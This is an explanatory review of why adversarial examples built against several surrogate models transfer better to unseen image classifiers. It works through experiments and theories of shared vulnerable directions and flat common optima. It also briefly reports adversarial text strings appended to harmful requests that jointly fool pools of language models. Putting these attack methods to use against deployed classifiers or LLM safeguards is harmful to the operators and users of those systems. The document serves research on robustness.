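# Why attacking several surrogate models makes adversarial examples transfer better

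## What an ensemble transfer attack is and what a theory of it must explain

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would hardly notice the change. Anyone who has the model can compute one. Training a network adjusts its weights to lower the loss, which measures its error on the true label. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, often in ten or more small steps. The altered image frequently fools other models too, including ones the attacker has no access to. Researchers call this transfer, and it lets an attacker compute an adversarial example on a public network and submit it to a commercial classifier whose parameters are secret.

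A surrogate model is a known model on which the attacker computes the adversarial example, and the target model is the unseen model under attack. The task would be trivial if the attacker could replace the input with a picture of something else, so the attack must stay within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change to the input allowed in a stated norm. A common choice is ε = 16 in the maximum norm for pixel values from 0 to 255, so no single value may change by more than 16. An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a targeted attack therefore has one acceptable answer instead of 999. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that succeed under the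 definition for that type of attack.

An ensemble attack optimises one perturbation against several surrogates together. In roughly the notation of Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, the attacker looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(\theta_i; x'),\, y\big)$$

where x is the clean image, y its true label, f(θᵢ; x′) the output of the i-th of N surrogates with parameters θᵢ, and ℓ the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired wrong label in place of y and minimises instead. Rather than averaging losses, the attacker can average the surrogates' logits (the raw class scores, before the network turns them into probabilities) and take one loss of the average. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared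 these options and found that averaging logits did better on every model they held out.

The attacker maximises the average loss over N known networks and hopes that the resulting example will also raise the loss of the target model, which does not appear in the formula. A theory of ensemble attacks has to explain why this works and when it fails.

### The first ensemble experiments

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five ImageNet networks: three residual networks of different depths (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 images that all five classified correctly and hand-picked a target label for each that was far in meaning from the true one. They then attacked each network in turn, using the other four as surrogates, singly or together. They measured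 the perturbation afterwards, as the root-mean-square change in pixel value, rather than capping it.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The single-surrogate columns show the range over the four possible surrogates. The untargeted success rates were calculated from the accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported.

| Target model | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
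|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81 | 100 | 1–5 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87 | 99 | 1–2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83 | 98 | 0–2 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 79–81 | 94 | 1–2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95 | 95 | 0–1 | 11 |

Untargeted transfer was already common with one surrogate. The ensemble made it nearly certain, and did so with smaller perturbations, about 17 against about 23. (On GoogLeNet the best single surrogate, VGG-16, equalled the ensemble, though it needed the larger change.)

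Targeted transfer, by contrast, rarely worked with one surrogate but became feasible with four. Examples built on a single network made that network predict the chosen label at least 97% of the time, but made any other network do so at most 5% of the time. A larger perturbation does not explain the difference, because both targeted columns come from perturbations of about 30 to 31. When Liu and colleagues raised the single-surrogate perturbation from 23 to 31, the success rate did not change.

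The size of the targeted gain depends heavily on the target model. Each residual network, when held out, still had two similar networks among the surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had none and showed lower rates. With 100 images, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so the order among the residual networks means little, but the drop to GoogLeNet is far too large to be due to chance. Architectural similarity can't fully explain transfer, though, because in the untargeted single-surrogate runs, examples built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those built on either of the two deeper residual networks.

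Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier with unknown training data and a different set of labels. Clarifai returned labels close to the intended one for 2% of 100 targeted examples built on VGG-16 and 18% of 100 built on an ensemble. The researchers judged closeness by eye, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Having several surrogates was not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues ran the targeted ensemble attack with a single gradient step instead of a hundred iterations, success fell to 1% or less, even on the surrogates. A single step searches along only one line through image space. They mapped a plane around one photograph that included VGG-16's gradient direction, and no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels within it. A line is therefore unlikely to reach the one label the attacker wants.

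### Nearly orthogonal gradients, similar boundaries

Liu and colleagues measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between two models' loss gradients at the same clean image, and found averages between 0.01 and 0.04. A cosine of 0.04 is an angle of about 88 degrees, and they called the gradients orthogonal. These measurements don't fit the intuitive explanation that an example transfers because the two models' gradients point the same way.

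That is nearly right, but the small difference from zero may matter. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±0.003, which would average out to nearly zero over 100 images. The measured values are therefore small but well above chance, at least if one treats the gradients as random vectors, though real image gradients are not quite random.

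Averaging makes a difference here too. Suppose that all models have gradients of equal length and that every pair has cosine c. The average of N surrogate gradients then has the following cosine with the gradient of an unseen model:

$$\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)c}}$$

With c = 0.02 and N = 4, this comes to about 0.039, roughly double the single-surrogate value. If the four members' gradients are orthogonal and equal in length, the ensemble's gradient has a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 with each of them, an angle of 60 degrees. This corrects Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to each member's.

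The decision boundaries looked much more alike than the gradients did. In the mapped plane, the regions in which the five networks gave the correct label had closely matching outlines. Liu and colleagues drew a second plane through a targeted example built on every network except ResNet-101. The regions in which the four surrogates assigned the target label lined up well. ResNet-101 also assigned it, in a much smaller region with almost the same centre. These pictures come from one photograph and prove little, but they suggest that a theory must explain why models whose gradients point in different directions still make errors in overlapping places. On examples built on VGG-16, when two networks were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label between 12% and 40% of the time.

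### The perturbation as something trained

Dong and colleagues compared computing an adversarial example to training a model, an analogy that has shaped most later work. The perturbation corresponds to the trained parameters, and the surrogates correspond to the training data. Success on the surrogates corresponds to low training error, and transfer to an unseen target corresponds to generalisation. In this analogy, an ensemble helps for the same reason that more training data helps.

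The analogy helps explain why running an attack for more steps can make it transfer worse. On a single surrogate, the plain iterative attack reached almost 100% success within ten steps, but its success on other models gradually fell as the number of steps grew. This looks like overfitting, because the perturbation keeps adapting to peculiarities of the one network used to compute it. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, largely prevented the decline.

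The overfitting analogy also fits the ensemble results. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16 in the maximum norm, and four networks, three from Google's Inception family and a ResNet-152. With the plain iterative attack, single surrogates fooled the other networks 16% to 38% of the time, and ensembles of three fooled the held-out network 44% to 72% of the time. In every case the ensemble beat the best single surrogate at the same budget. The one-step attack gained less, going from 25–35% to 36–46%. The analogy would lead us to expect this, because a perturbation that hardly fits its surrogates has little overfitting to reduce.

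They made this argument in one paragraph of their discussion section and did not derive it. The analogy with training data holds only to the extent that surrogates resemble a proper sample, but researchers download surrogates from a short list of popular networks, most of them trained on the same photographs. Yao and colleagues later formalized the idea.

### What needs explaining

The best-established fact is that adversarial examples made against several surrogates transfer better than those made against one, and the targeted results of Liu and colleagues show this most starkly. A theory should also explain why the gain is so much greater for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

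Success also grows with the number of surrogates. Yao and colleagues trained small networks on three small-image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and used up to 18 of them at once to attack a separate ResNet-18. The success rate rose with the number of networks on all three datasets. However, they added simple fully connected networks first and convolutional ones later, so the later additions were also more like the target. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of their type. The choice of surrogates has its own effect on success, and researchers disagree about whether they should be as different from one another as possible.

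Ensemble attacks sometimes transfer poorly. Dong and colleagues attacked networks that others had hardened by training them on adversarial examples. They made their examples using six surrogates, two of them hardened in the same way. The examples fooled those surrogates more than 99% of the time, but fooled the held-out hardened network only 10% to 19% of the time without momentum and 23% to 40% with it.

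*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It benchmarks over a hundred attacks under common settings of 1,000 images and a budget of 16 in the maximum norm. The surrogates in its ensemble tests are four convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small local filters. The unseen targets include four vision transformers, which split the image into patches and relate them to one another, and five defences. The table compares the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone with the equal-weight ensemble, again in per cent.

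| Target | Untargeted, ResNet-50 alone | Untargeted, four convolutional surrogates | Targeted, four convolutional surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 14.5 | 32.2 | 0.0 |
| PiT (transformer) | 22.5 | 52.6 | 0.6 |
| Visformer (transformer) | 26.2 | 67.5 | 0.9 |
| Swin (transformer) | 28.1 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.6 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| HGD (denoiser) | 17.9 | 63.0 | 0.1 |
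| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| NRP (purifier) | 58.5 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| DiffPure (purifier) | 13.3 | 20.6 | 0.0 |

The ensemble more than doubles untargeted success on all four transformers. Against adversarial training and randomised smoothing, it adds three or four percentage points. Targeted transfer to transformers is close to zero, far below the 11% to 46% that Liu and colleagues saw between convolutional networks. Architecture may not be the only cause of this gap, because the perturbation budgets also differ. A cap of 16 per pixel value also caps the root-mean-square change at 16, about half of what Liu and colleagues used for targeted attacks.

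Wang and colleagues also describe ensemble attacks as consistently superior on convolutional networks. Their ensemble table can't support that as a claim about transfer, because its four convolutional networks are the surrogates. The plain ensemble's success rate of over 99% on them shows only that the optimisation worked. The table also gives little support to their advice that adaptive weights or gradient regularisation beat a plain average. Of the four methods they cite for it, only AdaEA had a higher overall average than the plain ensemble, by 0.3 points. Another, the Common Weakness Attack, which is designed to find flat points close to every surrogate's own optimum, did worse than the plain ensemble on all four transformers.

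A theory of transfer must consider more than the number of surrogates, because attacks that use only one can also transfer well. One attack in the benchmark, OPS, used ResNet-50 alone and fooled the four transformers between 90.6% and 97.1% of the time, well above any ensemble method tested. It does this by computing gradients through many randomly perturbed transformations, which arguably makes an ensemble out of one network, and the benchmark does not equalise the amount of computation each attack uses. Another attack, MEF, searches for flat regions of the loss and fooled the same transformers 68% to 89% of the time, also using ResNet-50 alone.

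There are three proposed explanations for these facts. According to the first, models share some directions in input space along which they are all vulnerable, and attacking several surrogates at once separates those directions from the ones peculiar to each network. According to the second, the best examples lie at flat points close to every surrogate's own optimum, where a somewhat different model is still likely to err. The third treats the surrogates and target as draws from one population of models, so that using more surrogates brings the average loss the attacker can compute closer to the expected loss over models the attacker has never seen.

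## The view that models share vulnerable directions

Networks trained on the same task with similar data tend to learn the same patterns, including some so faint that a small change to the pixels reverses them. On the shared-direction view, this is why adversarial examples transfer. A single surrogate's gradient mixes directions shared with other models and directions specific to that surrogate, and an attacker who has only that surrogate can't separate them. When the attacker averages gradients from several surrogates, the shared directions reinforce one another, while the model-specific ones largely cancel because they are mostly unrelated.

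### What averaging can gain

A simple model makes the argument precise. It is an illustration with invented values, not a measurement. Suppose that the gradient of model i at some image is

$$g_i = s + p_i, \qquad \|s\|^2 = 1, \quad \|p_i\|^2 = 9$$

where s is the same for every model and the private part pᵢ is orthogonal to s and to every other private part. One tenth of each gradient's squared length is then shared.

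Averaging N gradients leaves s unchanged and shrinks the squared length of the private remainder from 9 to 9/N. A new model's gradient overlaps with this average only through s, so their inner product is 1. Dividing by the two lengths gives the earlier formula for an averaged gradient, with c = 0.1:

$$\cos(\bar g_N,\, g_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10\,(1 + 9/N)}}$$

The cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four and 0.25 for sixteen, and it stays below 0.32 however many surrogates are used. As long as the loss is roughly linear, a step of fixed Euclidean length raises the target's loss in proportion to this cosine, so a step computed from sixteen surrogates raises it about 2.5 times as much as a step computed from one.

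The model predicts diminishing returns. The first three extra surrogates add about 0.08 to the cosine, and the next twelve add about the same amount. It also predicts a ceiling, because even a perfect estimate of s has a cosine of only 1/√10 with a gradient that is mostly private. In general the ceiling is √c. For the values of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured, the ceiling would be 0.1 to 0.2, still five to ten times the single-surrogate value.

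Adding surrogates with identical private components doesn't help, since their average is the same as any one of them. Partial overlap also limits the gain. If the private components have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, an unlimited number of surrogates does only as well as two with unrelated private components, reaching a cosine of 0.13 with the target. Overlap can help, however, when the target shares it. If the surrogates and the target are all residual networks, a quirk common to residual networks helps the attacker, as it may have done in Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks.

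Some attacks try to extract s better than averaging does. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) stacks the surrogates' gradients into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the matrix. In the model above, the leading direction is the average gradient, so the decomposition does no better than averaging. With four surrogates, the leading direction's singular value is √13 ≈ 3.6, barely above the value of 3 for the remaining directions. The method could do better than averaging if the models share several directions, or worse if one surrogate has an unusually long private gradient that dominates the matrix.

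### Counting orthogonal directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure the size of the shared region. For each image, they constructed as many mutually orthogonal perturbations that fooled one network as they could, then counted how many also fooled another.

Their method needs only one gradient. Let g be the source network's loss gradient, ε the largest Euclidean length allowed, and γ the rise in loss that the attacker needs. A perturbation r works, to first order, if r·g ≥ γ. A step straight along the gradient gains ε‖g‖, so the requirement is a fraction α = γ/(ε‖g‖) of the best possible gain. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest number of orthogonal perturbations meeting the requirement in d dimensions is

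$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\ d\right\}$$

The upper limit follows from the Pythagorean theorem. The squared projections of g onto orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most ‖g‖², and each must be at least α²‖g‖², so there can be at most 1/α² of them. To reach the limit, the k orthogonal vectors must all make the same angle with the gradient, as the three edges at the corner of a cube do with the diagonal from that corner. When Tramèr and colleagues did not know the required γ, they tried several values and kept the one that produced the most perturbations that caused misclassification.

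They ran this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44.28 orthogonal perturbations that fooled the source, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, where an average of 2.24 out of 15.18 directions transferred, but random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time.

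The experiment shows that the two networks err together over a wide region around the image, at least when one is a shallower version of the other. It does not show that they share about 25 separate weaknesses, because each of the k perturbations contains a piece of the same gradient. Even a perfectly linear classifier, which has a single vulnerable direction, would yield dozens of such perturbations if the budget ε were large enough. The count also depends on that budget, and by the formula, halving ε cuts it to a quarter.

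A second experiment gives better evidence of a common direction, because the direction was computed without using any model. Tramèr and colleagues calculated the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, then shifted every image of those digits by a distance of 4 along that line towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Guessing would score about 50%, so the same shift reduced the first three classifiers to about chance or worse.

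### Nearby boundaries, and a case without transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models lie. They started from a test image and moved in a straight line until the first model's prediction changed, then recorded how much earlier or later along the line a second model's prediction changed. They did this for adversarial directions, directions towards the nearest test image of another class, and random directions.

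For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one, in all three kinds of direction. With two neural networks, the first boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the boundaries was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had undergone adversarial training. Even then, the distance and the gap add up to 2.27, well below the attack's perturbation length of 5, so a typical perturbation crosses both boundaries. When the source model was a support vector machine, the gaps in its adversarial directions were much larger, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to the way their implementation handles several classes.

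Overshooting seems to help adversarial examples transfer. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a convex-optimisation method that can find smaller perturbations and stays within the region where the source network is exactly linear. Only 17% of its perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient method.

Decision boundaries that lie close together in random directions suggest that the models share more than a few weaknesses. The models may have learned nearly the same function, in which case a perturbation in any direction that goes far enough past one boundary will usually cross the others.

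Tramèr and colleagues then built a dataset on which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels in every image of a 3 or a 7, so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and matching signs in a 7. A quadratic classifier can use this cue by multiplying the two values, but a linear classifier can't, because neither pixel is informative without the other. Before the alteration, adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, an ordinary gradient perturbation still easily fooled the linear classifier, and flipping the sign of one central pixel easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation worked on the other classifier.

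Vulnerable models can therefore have different vulnerabilities, even when they see the same inputs. The example also shows a gap in the argument from cancellation. An attacker can fool both classifiers at once by adding the two perturbations together, and the combined perturbation would transfer to a new model of either type, although the surrogates share no vulnerable direction. Some of the benefit of an ensemble may come from covering several weaknesses instead of isolating a shared one.

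### Predictive but fragile features

Why would separately trained models have weaknesses in common at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace them to the data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ:

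$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, so two networks trained on samples from the same source are likely to rely on many of the same non-robust features.

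To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it the class after its true one in a fixed rotation, and then relabelled the image with that class. Every picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person, but all of them now carried the same wrong label. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled images. Its accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Since the visible content of the training images was paired with wrong labels, the network must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

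Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, but the prediction is a genuine one because how well each architecture learned was measured without attacking it.

In a version of the experiment with random labels, the model can also learn from robust features. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that these features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the model's 88% accuracy. The rotated labels largely avoid this problem because robust features then lead to the wrong answer.

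*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that fragile features do not explain all adversarial examples. Nakkiran in effect reversed an ensemble attack. He attacked one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while using the gradients of ten others, trained from different starting points, to keep those ten correct. The examples still produced the chosen wrong label on the attacked network 98.6% of the time. On a freshly trained ResNet-18 they did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. A network trained on relabelled examples of this kind learned nothing useful from them, scoring only 2.5% on ordinary images.

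In the shared-plus-private model, the average of ten gradients has a cosine of 0.73 with s, so using it to steer the attack should remove most of what transfers. This is roughly what happened on a network that took no part in the attack. However, besides subtracting the shared part, Nakkiran's extra term pushes the image towards its true class on the other ten networks, which could itself make a new network harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that it strengthens the link between transfer and fragile features, because the examples that failed to transfer were also useless for learning.

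It is less clear how widely models share these directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different objectives, including supervised learning, contrastive learning (which teaches a network to match different views of one image) and reconstructing masked images. Fragile features that were useful in one type of training lost their usefulness in another, and adversarial examples hardly transferred between types. This evidence suggests that the data alone does not determine which directions models share.

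### Models fooled into different answers

If two models rely on the same fragile features, a perturbation should mislead them in the same way. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* by separating cases where the target model gives the same wrong answer as the source from cases where it gives a different wrong answer. They used three ten-class image datasets and networks that ranged from different architectures to earlier training stages of the source.

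Most fooled targets made the same mistake. The rate of same mistakes had correlations above 0.99 with the overall fooling rate, and it fell as the models' decision boundaries moved apart. We would expect these results if the models used common features.

However, models always made some different mistakes on the same adversarial examples. On the STL-10 dataset, a one-step targeted attack caused different mistakes about 20% of the time, even between networks with the same architecture and initial weights. Larger perturbations made models share the same mistake more often without reducing how often they made different ones. Waseda and colleagues propose that a perturbation can carry fragile features of several classes at once and that models weight them differently. They report evidence that examples causing different mistakes contain features of both wrong classes.

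An invented example shows why this could make ensembles especially valuable for targeted attacks. Suppose model A gives "dog" patterns a weight of 2 and "frog" patterns a weight of 1, and model B does the reverse. An attack on A with the target "dog" happens to add three units of dog pattern and two of frog. A's scores are 6 for dog and 2 for frog, so the attack succeeds without removing the frog pattern. B's scores are 3 for dog and 4 for frog, so its output is "frog". An untargeted attacker would count that as a success and a targeted attacker as a failure. If B had also been a surrogate, the attack would have had to reduce the frog pattern, and one unit less gives B scores of 3 for dog and 2 for frog. An attack can make both models err because they respond to the same patterns, but producing a particular wrong answer also requires the right balance among those patterns, which a single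 surrogate constrains poorly.

### How nearly orthogonal gradients can still transfer

The large size of the perturbations makes the low gradient alignment that Liu and colleagues measured weaker evidence against this view. Their single-surrogate perturbations changed pixel values by about 23 in root mean square. If the cosine between such a perturbation and the target's gradient is 0.02, the perturbation's component along that gradient has a root mean square of about 0.46, less than half of one grey level out of 255. If a change that small along its own gradient is enough to fool the target, the transferred example will fool it too, provided that the rest of the perturbation doesn't counteract the change.

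A gradient is also a purely local measurement and can be a poor guide to where a boundary lies. Take two classifiers that decide by the sign of a score:

$$f_A = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_2), \qquad f_B = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_3)$$

At the point (1, 0, 0) the gradients are (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10), and the cosine between them is 1/101, or about 0.01. But the ripple changes each score by at most 0.01, so both boundaries stay within 0.01 of the plane x₁ = 0. Any perturbation that lowers x₁ by slightly more than 1 fools both classifiers, whatever it does to the other coordinates.

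As in the results of Liu and colleagues, the gradients in this example hardly agree, yet the boundaries have nearly the same outline. The example also shows where the shared-plus-private model underestimates transfer. An attack that takes many steps soon stops gaining from the ripple but keeps gaining from movement along x₁. Over a long path, the shared part can therefore make up most of the perturbation even though it is a small fraction of every gradient, so the ceiling of 0.32 need not apply. Whether real networks contain such ripples would have to be tested empirically.

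### Whether shared directions explain transfer

The view is circular if the only evidence that two models share a vulnerable direction is that an example transfers between them. The 24.87 transferable directions on MNIST have this problem, because Tramèr and colleagues identified them by testing the target. This problem doesn't affect the difference between class means, the relabelled training sets or Nakkiran's reversed ensemble attack, because in each case the researchers specified the shared part before they looked at a new model. With these results, the view helps explain transfer, though mostly on small images and between networks with similar training.

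Attempts to observe the shared directions directly have had mixed results. *PubDef* (2023), a study of defences against transfer attacks, applied principal component analysis to 264 transferred versions of a single CIFAR-10 image to see whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation. It reports some evidence of this, for three sample images, when the source networks had been adversarially trained.

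*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests this view more directly. For each network, Wang, Zheng and colleagues marked every pixel value as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive, according to the sign and size of the loss gradient there, and compared the resulting maps. The maps of ordinary classifiers were noisy, and their sensitive regions matched only weakly. In adversarially trained classifiers, the sensitive regions were concentrated in the same meaningful parts of the image, even across architectures.

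Adversarial examples also transferred slightly better between adversarially trained classifiers than between ordinary ones. With a budget of 4 in the maximum norm, a plain iterative attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time on average. The same attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled three other adversarially trained classifiers 4.5% of the time. The contrast is greater than it looks because even direct attacks on the adversarially trained targets succeed only 14% to 42% of the time. Examples built on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, even though the two share an architecture.

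Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that common test settings may overstate how much models' vulnerable directions overlap. With the usual perturbation budget of 16, examples built on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. Examples built on one of those four, a ResNet-50, fooled the other three 6.2% of the time on average. They suggest that large perturbations may damage the image itself, which would lower accuracy even if the models shared no vulnerable direction.

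Under the shared-plus-private model, another reading is that adversarial training removes most of a network's private part. A single hardened surrogate would then already point almost along s, and should do as well as a very large ensemble of ordinary ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) partly supports this reading by arguing that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as sturdier ones. A targeted attack from the hardened Swin would help decide between the two readings, because merely damaging a picture is unlikely to produce one chosen label.

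These comparisons all use one surrogate at a time, without changing the models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) instead changed how much the models had in common. They measure the smallest number of distinct perturbations of one input that together fool a given fraction of a pool of models. Computing this number exactly is intractable, so they attack the whole pool at once, set aside the models the attack fools, and repeat on the rest until they have fooled the required fraction. The number of perturbations they use is an upper bound on the smallest number needed.

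On MNIST, fooling a pool of networks with varied architectures and training took more perturbations than fooling a pool whose members differed only in their initial weights. This comparison is confounded because the varied pool included convolutional networks, which may be harder to fool individually. In a more informative follow-up, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 networks from the varied pool and trained them further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. The number of perturbations needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. The common source of labels apparently made the networks' weaknesses overlap without making each network weaker.

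They found a similar pattern in language models, where the perturbations were strings of text added to harmful requests. In a pool of eight models from five developers, fooling all of them took an average of 5.4 strings before training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and 4.1 afterwards. This effect was harder to separate from individual weakness than the one on MNIST. In a pool of ten smaller models, the collective measure fell by 15.0% and the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%, so part of the collective decline may have occurred only because each model had become easier to break.

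## The view that flat, neighbouring optima transfer

Even if models share vulnerable directions, two adversarial images that fool every surrogate equally well may transfer very differently. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed that adversarial images transfer best when the loss changes little around them and they lie close to a peak of each surrogate's own loss. They call such a point a common weakness, and they tested the idea on image classifiers, object detectors and, in a small trial, Google's chatbot Bard.

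### Curvature and distance

For each model i in the population, let pᵢ be the peak of its loss nearest to the adversarial example x. Chen and colleagues approximate the loss around that peak by a quadratic. (They minimise the negative of the loss, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.)

$$\ell_i(x) \approx \ell_i(p_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

The matrix Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss at the peak with their signs reversed, and describes how steeply the loss falls in each direction. There is no linear term because the gradient is zero at a peak. The last term is the shortfall, which is how much loss the attacker misses by ending at x instead of pᵢ. In one dimension, with a curvature of 2 and a distance of 3, the shortfall is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9. Halving the curvature would halve the shortfall, and halving the distance would quarter it.

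The expected loss over the population is the average height of the peaks minus the average shortfall. Chen and colleagues leave the heights out of their analysis, citing results that local optima in neural networks have almost the same value as the global optimum. Those results are about optimising a network's weights during training, but the attack optimises the image. Peak heights clearly differ between models when the attack must stay within a budget, since adversarial training is designed to keep them low.

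It's also doubtful that smooth peaks exist. Standard residual networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of image space. Within each region, the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label, is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl), so it can't have a peak in the interior. The peaks must lie on creases between regions or at the edge of the budget. Second derivatives don't exist at a crease, and the gradient need not be zero at the edge, so the expansion isn't strictly valid in either place. It may still describe the landscape fairly well at the scale of an attack's steps, where the creases blur together, but this needs to be tested empirically.

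### Separating the two factors

The shortfall mixes curvature and distance. To treat them separately, Chen and colleagues bound its average by a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i (x-p_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|H_i\|_F \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\|x-p_i\|_2^2$$

‖Hᵢ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The inequality always holds for a single model, because a quadratic form can't exceed the norm of the matrix times the squared length of the vector. Splitting the average into two requires a further assumption, and Chen and colleagues assume that curvature and distance have zero covariance.

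That assumption is slightly too weak, because the bound contains the squared distance. Suppose a third of the models have their peak at distance 0 with curvature 2, a third at distance 1 with curvature 1, and a third at distance 2 with curvature 2. Curvature and distance are then uncorrelated. The average curvature times the average squared distance is 5/3 × 5/3 ≈ 2.78, but the average of curvature times squared distance is (0 + 1 + 8)/3 = 3, which breaks the bound. Assuming full independence, which they also mention as plausible, would repair the proof.

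Curvature and distance are unlikely to be independent for the surrogates, however, because the attack tends to end up closer to the peaks of sharply curved losses. Take two surrogates in one dimension, one with curvature 9 and its peak at 0, the other with curvature 1 and its peak at 1. Their average loss is highest at 0.1, much nearer the sharp peak. The true average of curvature times squared distance is 0.45. The bound gives 2.05, which is valid but more than four times too large. Unseen target models don't affect where the attack ends up, so the relation between curvature and distance may be different for them than for the surrogates.

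The bound also ignores direction. It counts sharp curvature even in directions along which x and the model's peak hardly differ, where it does the attacker no harm. In 150,000 dimensions, the Frobenius norm can be up to about 390 times the largest curvature in any single direction. Reducing the bound may therefore not help the attacker, although lower curvature and shorter distances do reduce the shortfall, all else being equal.

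### From the surrogates' peaks to the target's

An attacker can measure distances only to the surrogates' peaks. To relate these to the distance to the target's peak, Chen and colleagues assume that the peaks of all models are normally distributed around a population optimum, with the same variance in every direction, and that the ensemble's optimum is the plain average of the surrogates' peaks. They then compare two candidate end points with an F-test, the standard test of whether two samples come from populations with different variances. If the surrogates' peaks are significantly more spread out around one candidate than around the other, Chen and colleagues conclude that the same is true of the peaks of the whole population.

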